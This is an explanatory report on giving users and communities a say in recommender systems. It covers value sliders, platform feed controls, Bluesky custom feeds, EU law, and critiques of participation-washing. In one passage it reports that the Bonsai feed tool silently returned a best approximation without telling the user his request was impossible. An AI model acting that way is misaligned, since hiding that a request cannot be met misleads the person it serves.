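GPT-4o rates each post from 0 to 6 on all 19 values at once. Users set a weight for each value from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and a post's score is again the sum of its ratings times the weights. A post rated 6 for caring gets 6 points for that value if the user sets caring to 1, and −6 if the user sets it to −1. If a user sets tradition to 1 and personal security to 0.25, a security rating of 4 adds as many points as a tradition rating of 1. Posts with equal scores stay in the order X gave them.

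The formula does not account for the circle of values. A user can set both achievement and caring to 1, and the software will promote posts that express either. The conflict arises only because few posts fit at the top of a feed, so each boast about a promotion takes a place that could have gone to a post about helping a neighbour. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that separate sliders hide some of these conflicts from the user. The 47 participants who could move every slider tended to treat adjacent values alike and opposite values differently, but the tendency was weak, with an average correlation of 0.15.

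These participants' slider weights also only partly matched their personal values. For 94% of them, the slider settings correlated positively with their answers to a standard questionnaire about what matters to them in life, but the average correlation was 0.39. Some people use a value as a substitute for a topic. In a separate study, 13 people talked through their choices, and one raised the achievement slider to get more posts about artificial intelligence. He also got posts by a motivational speaker, whom he ended up liking.

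### Telling a value-ranked feed from X's own

Sliders give people little control if they cannot notice what the sliders do, so Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested whether users could distinguish a feed ranked by their values from X's ordinary feed.

Study 1 tested one value at a time. The 141 participants, all X users in the United States, installed an extension that collected posts from their feeds, then filled in the questionnaire about their values. In each of four trials, the software made two feeds of 20 posts from a pool of up to about 270. One contained the posts that scored highest on a value the participant held strongly, and the other contained the posts that X had ranked highest. Participants saw the two unlabeled feeds side by side and had to say which contained more of that value.

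They chose correctly in 76.1% of trials, when guessing would have produced 50%. Just over a third of them were right all four times, compared with the 6% that guessing would produce. Results varied a good deal between values:

| Value | Trials | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | 16 | 93.8% |
| Caring | 39 | 89.7% |
| Equality | 55 | 89.1% |
| Societal security | 45 | 75.6% |
| Independent thoughts | 84 | 72.6% |
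| Independent actions | 71 | 62.0% |
| Respect | 17 | 47.1% |

Some values had few trials, so their percentages are rough. Respect, which the theory defines as avoiding upsetting or harming others, was the only one of the 19 to score below 50%, perhaps because posts that avoid upsetting people may have no distinctive features. The results for independent thoughts and independent actions are more worrying, because these values were among the harder ones to recognise and so many participants held them strongly that they accounted for over a quarter of all trials. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest that these ideas are difficult to convey, and that X's ranking may already favour posts expressing openness to change, which would make the two feeds more alike.

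In Study 2, 250 new participants set the weights themselves. Everyone saw 19 sliders, but the researchers randomly assigned how many each person could move, either one to five or all 19. Participants adjusted the sliders while watching their feed change. Then, in four trials with new posts, they had to distinguish the feed ranked by their weights from X's feed.

Users who had moved exactly one slider correctly identified their feed in 72.6% of trials, compared with 61.5% for users who had moved more than one. Guessing would be right half the time, so if people either recognised their feed or guessed, users with one slider recognised it in about 45% of trials and users with several in about 23%.

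Recognition dropped between one slider and several but did not keep falling after that, and people with all 19 available still scored 61.0%. The researchers found no significant overall decline as the number of sliders increased. They compared one slider with several only after seeing this pattern, though an earlier pilot study had also suggested a drop. People with more sliders did not report significantly more effort. Some who could move only a few found it hard to choose between values they cared about, and some who could move all 19 felt overwhelmed.

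Jahanbakhsh and colleagues think recognition dropped because people had to keep several ideas in mind at once. In a follow-up, they gave 69 other people the same task but replaced X's feed with a random shuffle of the posts. People with one slider were right in 71.1% of trials, and people with all 19 in 69.4%. The groups were small, but if mental effort were the whole explanation, recognition should have dropped here too. Perhaps X's ranking already promotes some of the values that people combine, so X's feed is more like their own mixture than like a feed built around one value.

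The more detail people give about what they want, the harder they find it to recognise the resulting feed as theirs. This makes mistakes difficult to correct. If a user moves ten sliders and gets the wrong posts, the cause could be any of the sliders or the classifier. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest grouping values that people often want together, or letting users describe conditions in ordinary language, such as applying the value "caring" only to political posts. *Bonsai* (2025) already builds whole feeds from users' own descriptions.

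### What the weights cannot change

Both tools use a classifier for each value, much like those in values engineering, and one language model serves as all of the classifiers. The researchers chose the values, their definitions, the model and the formula, while users choose the weights. Users can therefore set trade-offs, which no classifier can determine for them, but only between the values the researchers chose.

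Alexandria's sliders don't cover values that describe a whole feed rather than individual posts. Its filter removed "diversity of content" but kept "diversity", which the library defines as appreciating and respecting cultural differences. Turning that slider all the way up promotes posts that praise cultural differences. The top twenty posts could all make the same argument and still each deserve a high rating, so a user who turned up "diversity" to hear from a wider range of people could get a narrower feed.

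Another limit is that the tools can only reorder posts that X's own ranking has already selected. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues measured how strongly each value appeared in participants' ordinary feeds, counting posts near the top more heavily. Pleasure and novelty came first by a wide margin. Values focused on the individual averaged 4.1, compared with 1.6 for values focused on society. A user who turns up connection to nature can only get the nature posts that X has selected, and if there are none, the slider does nothing. The new order was still almost unrelated to X's, with an average correlation of 0.06. But to bring in posts that X did not select, the weights would have to be applied at an earlier stage, which only the platform can do.

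Neither project shows that people were better off with the feeds they made. Alexandria's interviewees liked having control, but they had used the system for less than an hour. Recognising a feed's values is an even more indirect measure of benefit, because people can correctly identify a feed that emphasises tradition and still find it dull. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues call recognisability a necessary condition for a feed to reflect someone's values, but do not claim it proves a benefit. The partisan animosity experiment did measure how participants felt.

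The nearest evidence on satisfaction comes from *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026), which asked 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 to put together a news feed for an invented person, guided by values such as accuracy and diversity. The participants found the result more satisfying and of higher quality than a feed designed to maximise engagement. But they were judging their own work, and the feed was not for their own use. The study also excluded people whose behaviour already matched their stated preferences, who would have had less to gain. A convincing test would let people use the sliders for months and then see whether they kept their settings. Kolluri and colleagues themselves ask whether users would drift back to engagement ranking. If users did, that would support the platforms' claim that people prefer it.

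### When a feed suits its user but harms others

A ranking can give users what they want and still be bad for other people. In the Alexandria experiment, six of the 44 people with the full library turned up "offensive, abusive, harassing content or behaviors", while 16 turned it down. Some of the six may have wanted posts that oppose harassment, because the definition includes the word "addressing". If others wanted the abuse itself, the extension would have shown them more of it, and the people being abused could not have used a slider to stop it.

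Kolluri and colleagues worry most that value sliders could create filter bubbles of values. People's values correlate with their politics, so a conservative who turns up tradition and a progressive who turns up equality may each see less of the other side, even if neither intends to. The researchers respond that engagement ranking already creates such bubbles and gives users no explicit way out. This is a fair point, but the sliders would only help users who want to get out. The researchers also want platforms to encourage varied reading and to keep checking the effects on society.

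Some evidence suggests that most people would not choose selfish feeds. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues found that, in the feeds of the 47 participants who could use every slider, self-transcendence values such as caring and equality gained an average of 4.5 points, while self-enhancement values such as power and wealth gained 1.3. (Both could rise because the formula favours posts that express any value over posts that express none.) These participants knew that researchers would see their settings, which may have made their choices less selfish than usual. Averages also hide the few users whose choices do the most damage.

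One of the two safeguards Jahanbakhsh and colleagues propose is to add posts that express values a user has not asked for but that people of different outlooks appreciate, the principle behind Community Notes. Epstein and colleagues similarly suggest looking for "bridging values" that supporters of both parties hold, though they note that nobody yet knows which values these are or how well using them would work.

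The other safeguard limits how far anyone can move a value from what is usual in the population. Suppose that posts expressing tolerance make up between 1% and 20% of people's feeds, and that a tenth of users see less than 3%. The platform could make 3% the minimum, so that nobody could remove tolerance from their feed altogether. But this minimum depends on what other users see, so if most people turned tolerance down, it would fall too, and the protection would weaken when it was most needed.

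Both safeguards protect what readers see but do less for the people who write the posts. If many users turn equality down, someone who posts about a station without a lift loses readers, and no slider lets her object. A limit that took account of her would restrict how all users can adjust their feeds, so they could not each set it with their own sliders. They would need a rule for deciding it together, as the participants in Pittsburgh did, or the platform would decide it for them.

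## Feed controls and custom feeds on public platforms

The value sliders ran in browser extensions, which could only reorder posts that X had already selected. Platforms control every stage of their own ranking, and since late 2025 several have given users new ways to influence it. Most of these controls accept typed requests.

Meta first added a feed control to Reels, Instagram's short videos, in December 2025. It extended the control to Instagram's Explore page in April 2026 and to the main feed in June (Instagram, *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm*, 2025). Threads, Meta's text-based network, added its own control in February (Meta, *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature*, 2026), and Facebook followed in October (Hutchinson, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*, 2026). X made two additions in April (MacRumors, *X Rolls Out AI-Powered Custom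 Timelines for Premium Users*, 2026). Google announced typed requests for Discover, its feed of articles, in August (1492.vision, *The prompt-driven feed leaves the labs*, 2026). YouTube began testing Your Custom Feed, a prompt for its home page, in November 2025.

| Control | What the user enters | What changes | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram: Your Algorithm | Topics to see more or less of | Recommendations in the feed, Reels and Explore | No end date given |
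| Facebook: Your algorithm | Free text, or answers to questions about a post | The feed and Reels | Starts within the same session |
| Facebook: Show more / Show less | A tap on a post | The ranking score of that post and similar ones | Temporary |
| Threads: Dear Algo | A public post beginning with those words | The user's Threads feed | Three days |
| X: Custom Timelines | A choice from over 75 topics | A separate tab for the topic | While the topic stays pinned |
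| X: Snooze Topics | Topics to hide | The "For You" feed | 24 hours |
| Google: Discover | Topics or links to see more or less of | The Discover feed | Starts after a refresh |

InternetUA's *Facebook дозволить власними словами налаштувати стрічку й Reels* (2026) reports Meta's explanation that Facebook combines a user's typed request with existing information about that person's preferences when ranking content. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, the older "Show more" and "Show less" buttons temporarily raise or lower ranking scores.

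### What users cannot ask for

Instagram shows users the topics its software infers they like, so they can correct its mistakes. It also labels posts that appear because of one of those topics, for example with "From Running". A user who sees too many posts about marathons can therefore find the cause, which was hard to do with ten value sliders.

But the control only covers topics. People can't use it to ask for fewer ads (Engadget, *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026*) or for more posts from accounts they follow (Bell, 2026, *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*). Instagram tested further features in June, but Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram tests more algorithm controls*, found that they still left out some of users' biggest requests. Someone who thinks a feed is for hearing from friends can't express that by choosing topics.

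Dear Algo has a different drawback because its requests are public. That suits a basketball fan on the night of a game much better than a recovering alcoholic who wants to see fewer posts about drinking. It does let people copy one another, since anyone who reposts a request applies it to their own feed. Requests expire after three days, but Connor Hayes, the head of Threads, told Technology Magazine for *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'* that if people engage with a lot of the requested posts, the main algorithm should learn to keep showing them. Engagement therefore again determines whether a stated preference lasts.

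In 2025, Elon Musk said X users would be able to adjust their feeds by asking Grok no later than December of that year, Social Media Today reported. But in June 2026, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, was still showing a prototype. Roboin's *Musk and Bier say X needs to rethink its recommendation algorithm* (2026) describes how a user types a request and Grok turns it into sliders for the share of topics such as AI, science, gaming and sports. The example request was for more funny content and less politics, but it isn't obvious which of those sliders should move to make a feed funnier.

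Bier listed questions that X had not resolved: whether people can express what they want from a feed through such switches, whether X could turn even a perfectly stated preference into a timeline, and whether X should override someone's choice to avoid news when there is an earthquake or a terrorist attack. The first two are problems of elicitation and engineering, but the third is a conflict of values that better software would not settle.

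### Whether the buttons work, and who presses them

The strongest evidence on feed controls concerns older buttons on YouTube. In 2022 the Mozilla Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns for an open internet, published an audit called *Does This Button Work?* It used data from 22,722 people who had installed a browser extension that added a button for rejecting videos. Mozilla randomly assigned each person to a group, which determined which of four kinds of feedback the button sent to YouTube. In the control group, it sent none. The researchers then compared how often YouTube later recommended videos similar to the rejected ones.

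Even the most effective control, "Don't recommend channel", prevented fewer than half (43%) of these unwanted recommendations. Deleting a video from the watch history prevented 29%, and "Dislike" prevented 12%. "Not interested", the button whose name most closely matches what people want to tell YouTube, prevented the fewest, at 11%.

A later audit, *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2024), found the "Not interested" button more effective. Liu, Wu and Resnick used automated accounts to watch many videos on one topic, then tried different ways to remove that topic from the recommendations. "Not interested" worked best, removing 88% of the topic's recommendations from the home page on average, but it had little effect on the recommendations beside a video that was playing.

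The two results conflict less than they appear to, because the audits tested different kinds of use. The automated accounts had one artificial interest and pressed the same button repeatedly, whereas Mozilla's volunteers had years of varied viewing history and pressed it when something annoyed them. The button apparently can work on part of the site for someone persistent enough. Neither audit covers the typed controls, which give a platform far more information than a single tap.

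Liu and co-authors also surveyed 300 adult YouTube users in the United States and found that 44% did not know the "Not interested" button existed. About 83% of those who knew about it had used it to remove unwanted recommendations, or a little under half of the whole sample. That share is quite high for a button inside a menu, but it counts anyone who has pressed the button even once. A columnist at Social Media Today expects that few people will use Instagram's new controls and that Meta therefore risks little by offering them. This is a guess without usage figures, but it is reasonable given the history of such buttons.

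### Feeds that anyone can build

Bluesky, a social network similar to X, lets anyone create a custom feed that other users can adopt, whereas Instagram and X reserve feed creation for themselves. Each custom feed runs on its author's own server. When a user opens the feed, the Bluesky app gets a list of posts from that server and displays them. The feed lasts as long as somebody keeps the server running.

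Two third-party tools, SkyFeed and Graze, let people build custom feeds without writing a full program. Users combine filters for keywords, followed accounts and interactions, so a feed about bees might include every post that contains "pollinator" but not "crypto". This gives precise control to people willing to express what they want as rules. A participant in the *Bonsai* study who had built feeds this way said a feed could take hours to create and tune.

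*Bonsai* replaces the rules with ordinary language. A user describes the feed they want, and GPT-4o proposes where to look for posts and what to include or limit, all of which the user can edit. The software then collects recent posts from those places, and the language model scores each one for relevance from 0 to 10. The software removes posts that score 0 and ranks the rest by relevance, recency and popularity, using a weighted version of the Borda rule from the food donation project. The user chooses among four presets that balance the three measures differently.

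Suppose somebody asks for posts about bees and no politics. A senator's post about pesticides scores 0 and disappears, which leaves three posts. Popularity is the number of likes plus three times the reposts plus twice the replies. The software multiplies each post's Borda points on a measure (2, 1 or 0) by the measure's weight and adds up the results. With invented figures, and a weight of 0.7 for the favoured measure and 0.15 for each of the others, the results are as follows:

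| Post | Relevance | Age | Popularity | Total if relevance counts most | Total if popularity counts most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New study of wild bees | 9 | 20 hours | 18 | 1.40 | 0.30 |
| Beekeeper's photo | 6 | 1 hour | 63 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| Recipe for honey cake | 4 | 5 hours | 330 | 0.45 | 1.55 |

The order of the posts reverses even though the request is the same. A user who writes a careful description and then picks the preset for trending posts has made engagement a factor in the ranking again, perhaps without meaning to.

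The researchers tested the system in the summer of 2025 with 15 Bluesky users, who had it for a median of 11 days and gave interviews before and after. Together they built 36 feeds, and each user opened them between 8 and 264 times a week. Seven raters compared posts from 14 randomly chosen feeds with those feeds' instructions. They judged 70% of the posts relevant, 16% not relevant and 7% to be posts that the instructions should have kept out.

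Participants' experiences fell into three groups. Four participants put a lot of work into their feeds and thought it worthwhile. Five were content with the first result and left it mostly alone. The other six found that their first feed did not meet their expectations, and either stopped using it or started a different one. One participant wanted to be in control but also "to continue to be lazy" on social media.

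This evidence is more realistic than that from the value sliders because people used the feeds for days, but it is still limited. All but one of the participants were academics, and there was no comparison group. Bluesky's own recommendations are also weaker than those of larger platforms, so a custom feed can improve on them more easily. Uptake of custom feeds in general may be low. Only five of the 15 participants had used one before, and nine had read only their feed of followed accounts, although the participants were active users who had volunteered for a study of feeds.

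### What words can express that buttons cannot

Free text lets users attach conditions to their preferences. One Bonsai user enjoyed some people's posts about research but not their posts about politics. Muting those people would have removed both kinds of post, and muting 30 keywords had failed to keep politics out. Another user wanted his ordinary feed of followed accounts "without any US mention". A value slider couldn't separate these posts either, because it applies a single weight to everything that expresses the value.

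Text also lets people bring up matters the designers did not list. The Bonsai users asked for particular formats in 23 of the 36 feeds, certain kinds of source in 16, limits on language or place in 14, and a standard of quality or engagement in 12. Some requests came close to values, such as one to avoid "outrage-farming content", but most described subjects and sources. People given a blank box tend to say what they want to read about, and they may need a prompt such as the list of 78 values before they think about what they want a feed to do for them.

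Bonsai ignored its users' own likes and replies, which also had an unexpected benefit. One participant felt free to like a friend's post without worrying that similar posts would fill the feed. On an engagement-ranked platform, a like is both a message to the author and a signal to the recommender. Separating the two removes one reason engagement misrepresents what people want.

Turning a user's words into a ranking can fail at several points, and the first is writing the instruction. One participant wanted fewer posts recommending tools, but they weren't advertisements and he could not define them. Several participants wanted to point to examples instead. Others could have written the instruction but disliked doing so. One wanted to see less of a war for the sake of their mental health, but felt it was wrong to write this down when the people living through the war could not tune it out.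 A feed that learned the same preference from clicks would have spared them this discomfort, but it would not have prompted them to reflect on the preference.

Missing data is another cause. A participant asked for people in his area and for accounts followed by those he followed. Bonsai had no data on users' locations and could not search by who follows whom. It supplied its best approximation without notifying him that the request was impossible.

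Converting a typed request into feed actions can also introduce errors. Google's software turns each request into "see more" and "see less" actions, according to 1492.vision, which sells analysis of Discover to publishers. One of its examples is a request for less anxiety-inducing news. A calm report on a flood and a lurid one share a topic, so an action that works on topics would suppress both or neither. Users struggle to spot such errors. The Bonsai participants could usually connect a post to something they had written, but not to the source it came from, and some did not know which setting to change.

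Bonsai runs every candidate post for every feed through a large language model, which its designers consider too slow and expensive for a major network. A cheaper system would use the language model to interpret the user's request and simpler models to rank posts, but this adds another step at which meaning can get lost.

### What European law requires

In the European Union, users have a legal right to some choice over ranking. Article 27 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms, except those run by small companies, to explain the main parameters of their recommenders in plain language in their terms and conditions. They must state which criteria matter most and why, along with any options users have for changing the parameters. If a platform offers several options, users must be able to switch between them in the part of the interface where the recommendations appear. The article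 does not expressly require platforms to disclose the weights, so a platform could say that replies count for more than likes without saying how much more.

Article 38 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling. Profiling is the automated analysis of personal data to predict things such as someone's interests. Platforms usually offer a chronological feed of followed accounts. For recommended posts from strangers, Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* directs people who want non-personalised content to a search box rather than a feed.

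Platforms have a commercial reason to make these options inconvenient. Figures collected in the *Bonsai* paper show that Twitter users whom the company kept on a chronological feed saw about 38% fewer posts a day. When Meta tried partly chronological feeds in 2020, people spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram.

Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, took Meta to court because Facebook and Instagram returned users to a feed based on profiling after they had chosen one that wasn't. In October 2025, a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to keep Dutch users' choice of feed and make the option easy to reach, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay, up to €5 million. Meta said it would appeal. Social Media Today reported that X similarly opened in "For You" even for people who had last closed it in "Following", and that Grok now ranked "Following" as well unless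 users switched to chronological order.

The European Commission, which supervises the largest platforms, has so far focused mostly on issues other than users' choice of feed. In June 2025 it made a set of commitments by the shopping site AliExpress binding, including one to provide clearer information about its recommender. That December it fined X €120 million over verification badges, the advertising archive and researchers' access to data. In January 2026 it extended an investigation of X to the new Grok-based recommender, but that investigation is mainly about whether X has dealt with risks to society, and users' choice of feed is a minor part of it.

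The law guarantees users the right to opt out of profiling, but not a say in how the profiled feed works. Users who opt out lose all personalisation, including the parts they liked.

### How far this is participation

All these controls operate while the recommender is running. They give users what was earlier called "power to", but not "power over" the default, which decides what most people see most of the time. Epstein, Bernstein and other researchers surveyed 715 X users about their personal values and compared the answers with the posts in their feeds. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that X's default feed, "For You", was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them. The researchers attribute this to people often engaging with what they disagree with.

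Topic controls are a poor remedy for this. A user who wants political posts without contempt can either snooze politics for a day, which removes the whole subject, or leave it on and still see contemptuous posts. Companies also can and do change the default at will. In October 2026, Musk announced two changes to X's recommender that would make it depend less on likes, reposts and replies, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*. These changes may well serve people's values better than any slider, but users did not make them and could not have stopped them.

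The *Bonsai* paper warns of "user agency theatre", in which a company tries to keep its profitable ranking unchanged by pointing to controls that few people use. The term fits Instagram's control for people who want fewer ads or more posts from friends, but not for people whose complaint is about topics.

Providers have no such controls over how they are recommended, though users' requests affect them. 1492.vision found that typed requests in Discover mostly bring up articles that had almost never circulated there. This is good for small publishers, but it is also a finding the firm's customers would like to hear. A local reporter who loses readers because people snooze politics may never find out why. People who never use the platform have even less influence.

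Custom feeds on Bluesky come closest to shared decisions. A political scientist in the Bonsai study followed someone else's feed of political science journals. Whoever builds such a feed sets the objective for all its subscribers. A scholarly society could decide on the rules with its members and publish the result, much like the artists' collective in the scale of participation. Subscribers who dislike the rules can unsubscribe and stay on Bluesky. However, the Bonsai participants worked alone, and authors whose posts a feed excludes have no more say than they would on Instagram.

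Bier asked in a post on X whether an earthquake warning should reach someone who has asked for no news. A settings page cannot resolve this question, because it concerns that person, their neighbours and the emergency services. It would be a good subject for a panel that included all of them. Anyone could reply to the post, but Bier left the decision with the company.

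## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Participants in these projects decided very different things. Kiva's employees helped choose what to measure, donors in Pittsburgh had models that voted on where food should go, and Instagram users can pick topics for their own feeds. The scale Ekstrand and colleagues use, from consultation to co-production, captures how much authority people had. It has no level for people who adjust only their own feed, because they share no decision with the designers. Authority is only one thing to compare, and *From Preference Elicitation to Participatory ML* (Feffer, Skirpan and colleagues, 2023) proposes ten axes for judging participation.

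| Case | Who took part | Level | What they decided | How views were combined | What was measured | Did a live ranking change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiva interviews and workshops | Employees | Consultation, then involvement | Goals and metrics | Discussion, sorted by researchers | Opinions only | No sign of it |
| Fairness focus groups | 13 creators and dating app users | Involvement | Metrics | Discussion | Opinions only | No |
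| Archive and HERMES workshops | Experts, businesses, developers, outside groups | Involvement | Goals and metrics | Researchers merged or ranked the answers | Each group's priorities | None reported |
| Food donations in Pittsburgh | 23 staff, recipients, volunteers and donors | Participation, in part | Weights and each group's votes | Borda vote among models | Need, distance and spread, in a simulation | No sign of it |
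| School assignment | Families who applied | Consultation | Their own order of schools | Matching algorithm | Segregation, first choices | It assigned real places |
| Tournesol | About 10,000 volunteers | Involvement | Judgements of videos | Score near the 20% mark | No effect on viewing yet | Yes, its own list |
| Community Notes | Hundreds of thousands of volunteers | Involvement | Judgements of notes | Agreement across camps | Reposts | Notes yes, feed no |
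| Value sliders | X users in studies | Own feed only | Weights | Not combined | Whether users recognised their feed | Own feed, during the study |
| Platform feed controls | Any user | Own feed only | Mostly topics | Not combined | Effect of older buttons | Own feed |
| Custom feeds on Bluesky | Anyone who builds one | Builder has full control | Goals and rules | Builder decides | Relevance of posts | Yes, for subscribers |

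In the workshops and focus groups, people discussed goals and metrics, but no ranking is known to have changed as a result. Where a ranking did change, people mostly judged single items or adjusted their own feeds, and someone else had already decided the system's purpose. Bluesky is the exception because whoever builds a feed there decides its purpose, but the people who built feeds in the Bonsai study worked alone.

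Limited access explains part of this pattern, since researchers can run a workshop without a platform's permission but can't alter its ranking. Yet Kiva and 412 Food Rescue both cooperated with the researchers, and neither seems to have put the results into its ranking. Operators also find it easier to let outsiders make judgements than set goals. X can let volunteers rate notes without giving up any control over its feed, whereas a panel that chose the feed's metrics might choose ones that cost X money.

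Wherever a system combined people's views, its designers chose the rule for combining them. The Pittsburgh participants came closest to an exception, because they proposed how many votes each group should have. Nobody can rank the cases by success, because hardly any two measured the same thing. For example, there is no common unit for comparing a drop in reposts with a user's ability to recognise a feed.

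### Which missing values each method caught

No method fully dealt with all four of the ways in which a ranking can miss a value.

| Method | Unidentified value | One group's labels | Property of a list or market | Trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workshops and focus groups | Yes, on paper | Partly | Named, not measured | Described, without numbers |
| Food donation models | Partly, through earlier interviews | Yes, for the groups that took part | Partly, in a simulation | Yes |
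| Tournesol | No | Partly | No | In a user's own list |
| Community Notes | No | On the main political divide | No | No |
| Value sliders | Only values on the list | No | No | In a user's own feed |
| Typed requests and custom feeds | Yes, for one feed | Partly | No | Partly |

Open conversation was best at finding values that nobody had identified, such as the dating app users' wish to avoid unwanted exposure. A list can also prompt people, but it covers only the values someone thought to include.

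Participation corrected one-sided labels only when the right people took part. The Pittsburgh models changed how staff saw volunteers because volunteers had built some of those models. The sliders gave users no way to correct how the language model interpreted a value.

The sliders let each person settle trade-offs alone, which works only when the choice doesn't affect anyone else. The Pittsburgh project was the only one in which several groups produced weights for a decision that affected all of them.

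No method closed the gap for lists and markets in a running system. The Pittsburgh models distributed food more evenly, but only in a simulation, and stakeholders have not set the targets for the fairness agents designed for Kiva.

Participants would need system-wide figures, but existing research offers them little help with these. Ekstrand and colleagues point out that most work on explaining recommendations deals with single results and that few researchers have studied transparency for providers.

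Employees spoke for Kiva's borrowers and for the clients of Pittsburgh's food pantries. Delgado and colleagues found similar stand-ins in many AI projects, including teachers who stood in for children and actors who played patients. Stand-ins can report what is obvious from outside but, like the Pittsburgh staff, may misjudge what the people they represent want.

### Labour without influence

Critics have objected to much of what goes by the name of participatory AI. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn of "participation-washing", in which the appearance of participation makes an organisation's own plans look legitimate. They distinguish three forms of participation:

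- **Work.** People improve AI systems when they label pictures, solve the puzzles that prove they are human, or simply click through a website. They often do so without pay, and without having agreed to it.
- **Consultation.** Designers run a short project and ask various people for their views. When a workshop is merely a condition for getting a permit, as in some cities' planning rules, experts may ignore what they hear.
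- **Justice.** Designers and communities form long partnerships from which both benefit. Sloane and colleagues doubt that companies which profit from extracting data can do this well.

*Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) describes how large American companies adopted participatory design in the 1970s and 1980s to get better office products faster and for less money. Consumers got somewhat better products, but the method could work without benefiting the people who took part and was very unlikely to empower them. Birhane and colleagues also hold that people participate only if they know they are participating. By that standard, most of what a recommender learns from clicks does not count as participation.

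Participation was thin in most of the 80 projects that Delgado and colleagues surveyed. Only eight involved stakeholders in shaping the system's scope and purpose. Project leaders chose the participants in 74, and just three projects kept community stakeholders involved throughout. Sixty-eight collected preferences or values with methods such as surveys, interviews and role play, and 57 of those met participants only once. None let participants rule out AI, since all were AI projects from the start.

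Researchers told Delgado and colleagues that deadlines and budgets had forced them to scale back their plans. One admitted that "participatory" could mean two hours, and argued that this was better than nothing. Delgado and colleagues reply that it can be worse than nothing if it wastes people's time, strengthens existing hierarchies or replaces something more serious. Who is right depends on the purpose of the participation. Two hours with dating app users can teach an engineer a good deal without giving those users any say in what the engineer does next.

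Communities led 39 of the 131 projects in Mushkani's map, and only six were classed as public consultation. This looks more encouraging, but the map leaves out projects without a documented way for people to influence decisions, so it can't show how common such projects are.

The criticism applies to some of the recommender cases more than others. Kiva's employees mostly supplied views for others to act on. The Pittsburgh participants came back for up to five sessions and set real weights, but they didn't get to decide whether those weights were used. The complaint about unpaid labour applies best to Community Notes, whose volunteers do checking that X would otherwise have to pay for or do without. Still, they chose to join, they know what their ratings are for, and anyone can inspect the data. Sloane and colleagues recommend consent, a way to opt out, and pay. Paying raters would address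 the complaint about unpaid labour but would also give people a reason to open fake accounts.

### Small systems and large ones

Sloane and colleagues think the problem gets worse as a product grows. A company may consult people early on, when it is worth the money, and then expect the product to spread to new places at no extra cost. The early advice fits those places less and less well. The food rescue tool shows how this can happen. It left out food insecurity because there was no data covering every place it served.

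Ekstrand and colleagues would therefore start with small recommenders. They expect designs for global systems to come from combining the approaches of many local ones, and they think a market with more small and medium-sized platforms might be good for society anyway. For this to work, communities would need tools for adjusting a recommender without writing code, and methods that work with far less data than a large platform collects.

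This is sensible advice for a school library or an artists' collective. It is less convincing as a way to design a global feed, because somebody would have to combine the local designs. If one town's residents want local news first and another's want none, a company needs a rule for merging the two designs, which again raises the question of who chooses the rule.

Ekstrand and colleagues also concede that the pursuit of profit can conflict with sharing power. They treat this as a matter for continuing discussion and offer no solution. But profit can't be the only obstacle, since Kiva and 412 Food Rescue are non-profits.

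### Votes and panels on large platforms

Meta has tried both mass votes and representative panels, but neither gave users authority over a ranking rule. The votes, held between 2009 and 2012, were on documents such as Facebook's privacy policy. According to *A Democracy called Facebook?*, the company invited comments on proposed changes and held a vote if it received 7,000. The result was binding only if 30% of active users took part.

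| Vote | Turnout | Result | Facebook's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | 0.32% of users | About 75% for the new documents | Waived the 30% threshold and accepted the result |
| June 2012 | 342,632 people, about 0.04% | 87% against the changes | Adopted the changes |
| December 2012 | 668,872 people, under 0.07% | 88% against the changes | Adopted the changes |

The figures come from the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009), Silicon Republic's *Facebook vote gets low turnout, results ignored* and, for the last vote, Schrage's *Our Site Governance Vote* (2012). Facebook waived its turnout threshold when voters agreed with the company and applied it when they did not. By the end of 2012, a binding vote would have required more than 300 million people. The changes Facebook adopted that December also abolished the right to vote (ABC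 News, *Facebook Vote Ends, Along With Your Right to Vote on Facebook*, 2012).

Schrage, then a Facebook vice president, pointed out that the company had told users about the vote by email and in their feeds. He also said that users' comments had led to clearer wording on privacy controls and on sharing data with affiliated companies. Consultation therefore had some effect, although the vote had none. The low turnout was also a weakness, because fewer than one user in a thousand voted, and so small a group can't represent a billion users, especially when it is self-selected.

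A random sample largely avoids this. If 1,000 randomly chosen users answer a yes-or-no question, the result will usually be within about three percentage points of what all users would say, however large the platform is. A panel drawn this way can also hear from experts and discuss the question before answering, but almost all users are left out. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* describes this as a tension between broad participation, meaningful deliberation and political equality. Facebook's votes were open to everyone but involved little deliberation, while the Pittsburgh project spent hours with 23 people.

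Choosing a good panel does not settle how much power it has. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, set out five levels above a decision that the company makes alone. Suppose a panel wants to cut the weight of replies in a feed from 27 to 5:

1. The company reads the recommendation and does what it likes.
2. The new weight takes effect unless the company vetoes it by a procedure fixed in advance.
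3. The new weight takes effect, and the company can't veto it if it is legal and technically feasible.
4. The company must also call a binding panel whenever a set condition arises, such as a plan to double any weight.
5. Democratic bodies also decide when panels meet and how they work.

Meta's Community Forums on AI are meant to be representative, but they are at level 1 because they only inform the company's policies and products. The company's Oversight Board reaches level 4 when it makes binding rulings on individual posts, but its opinions on wider policy are advisory, and it was not designed to represent users.

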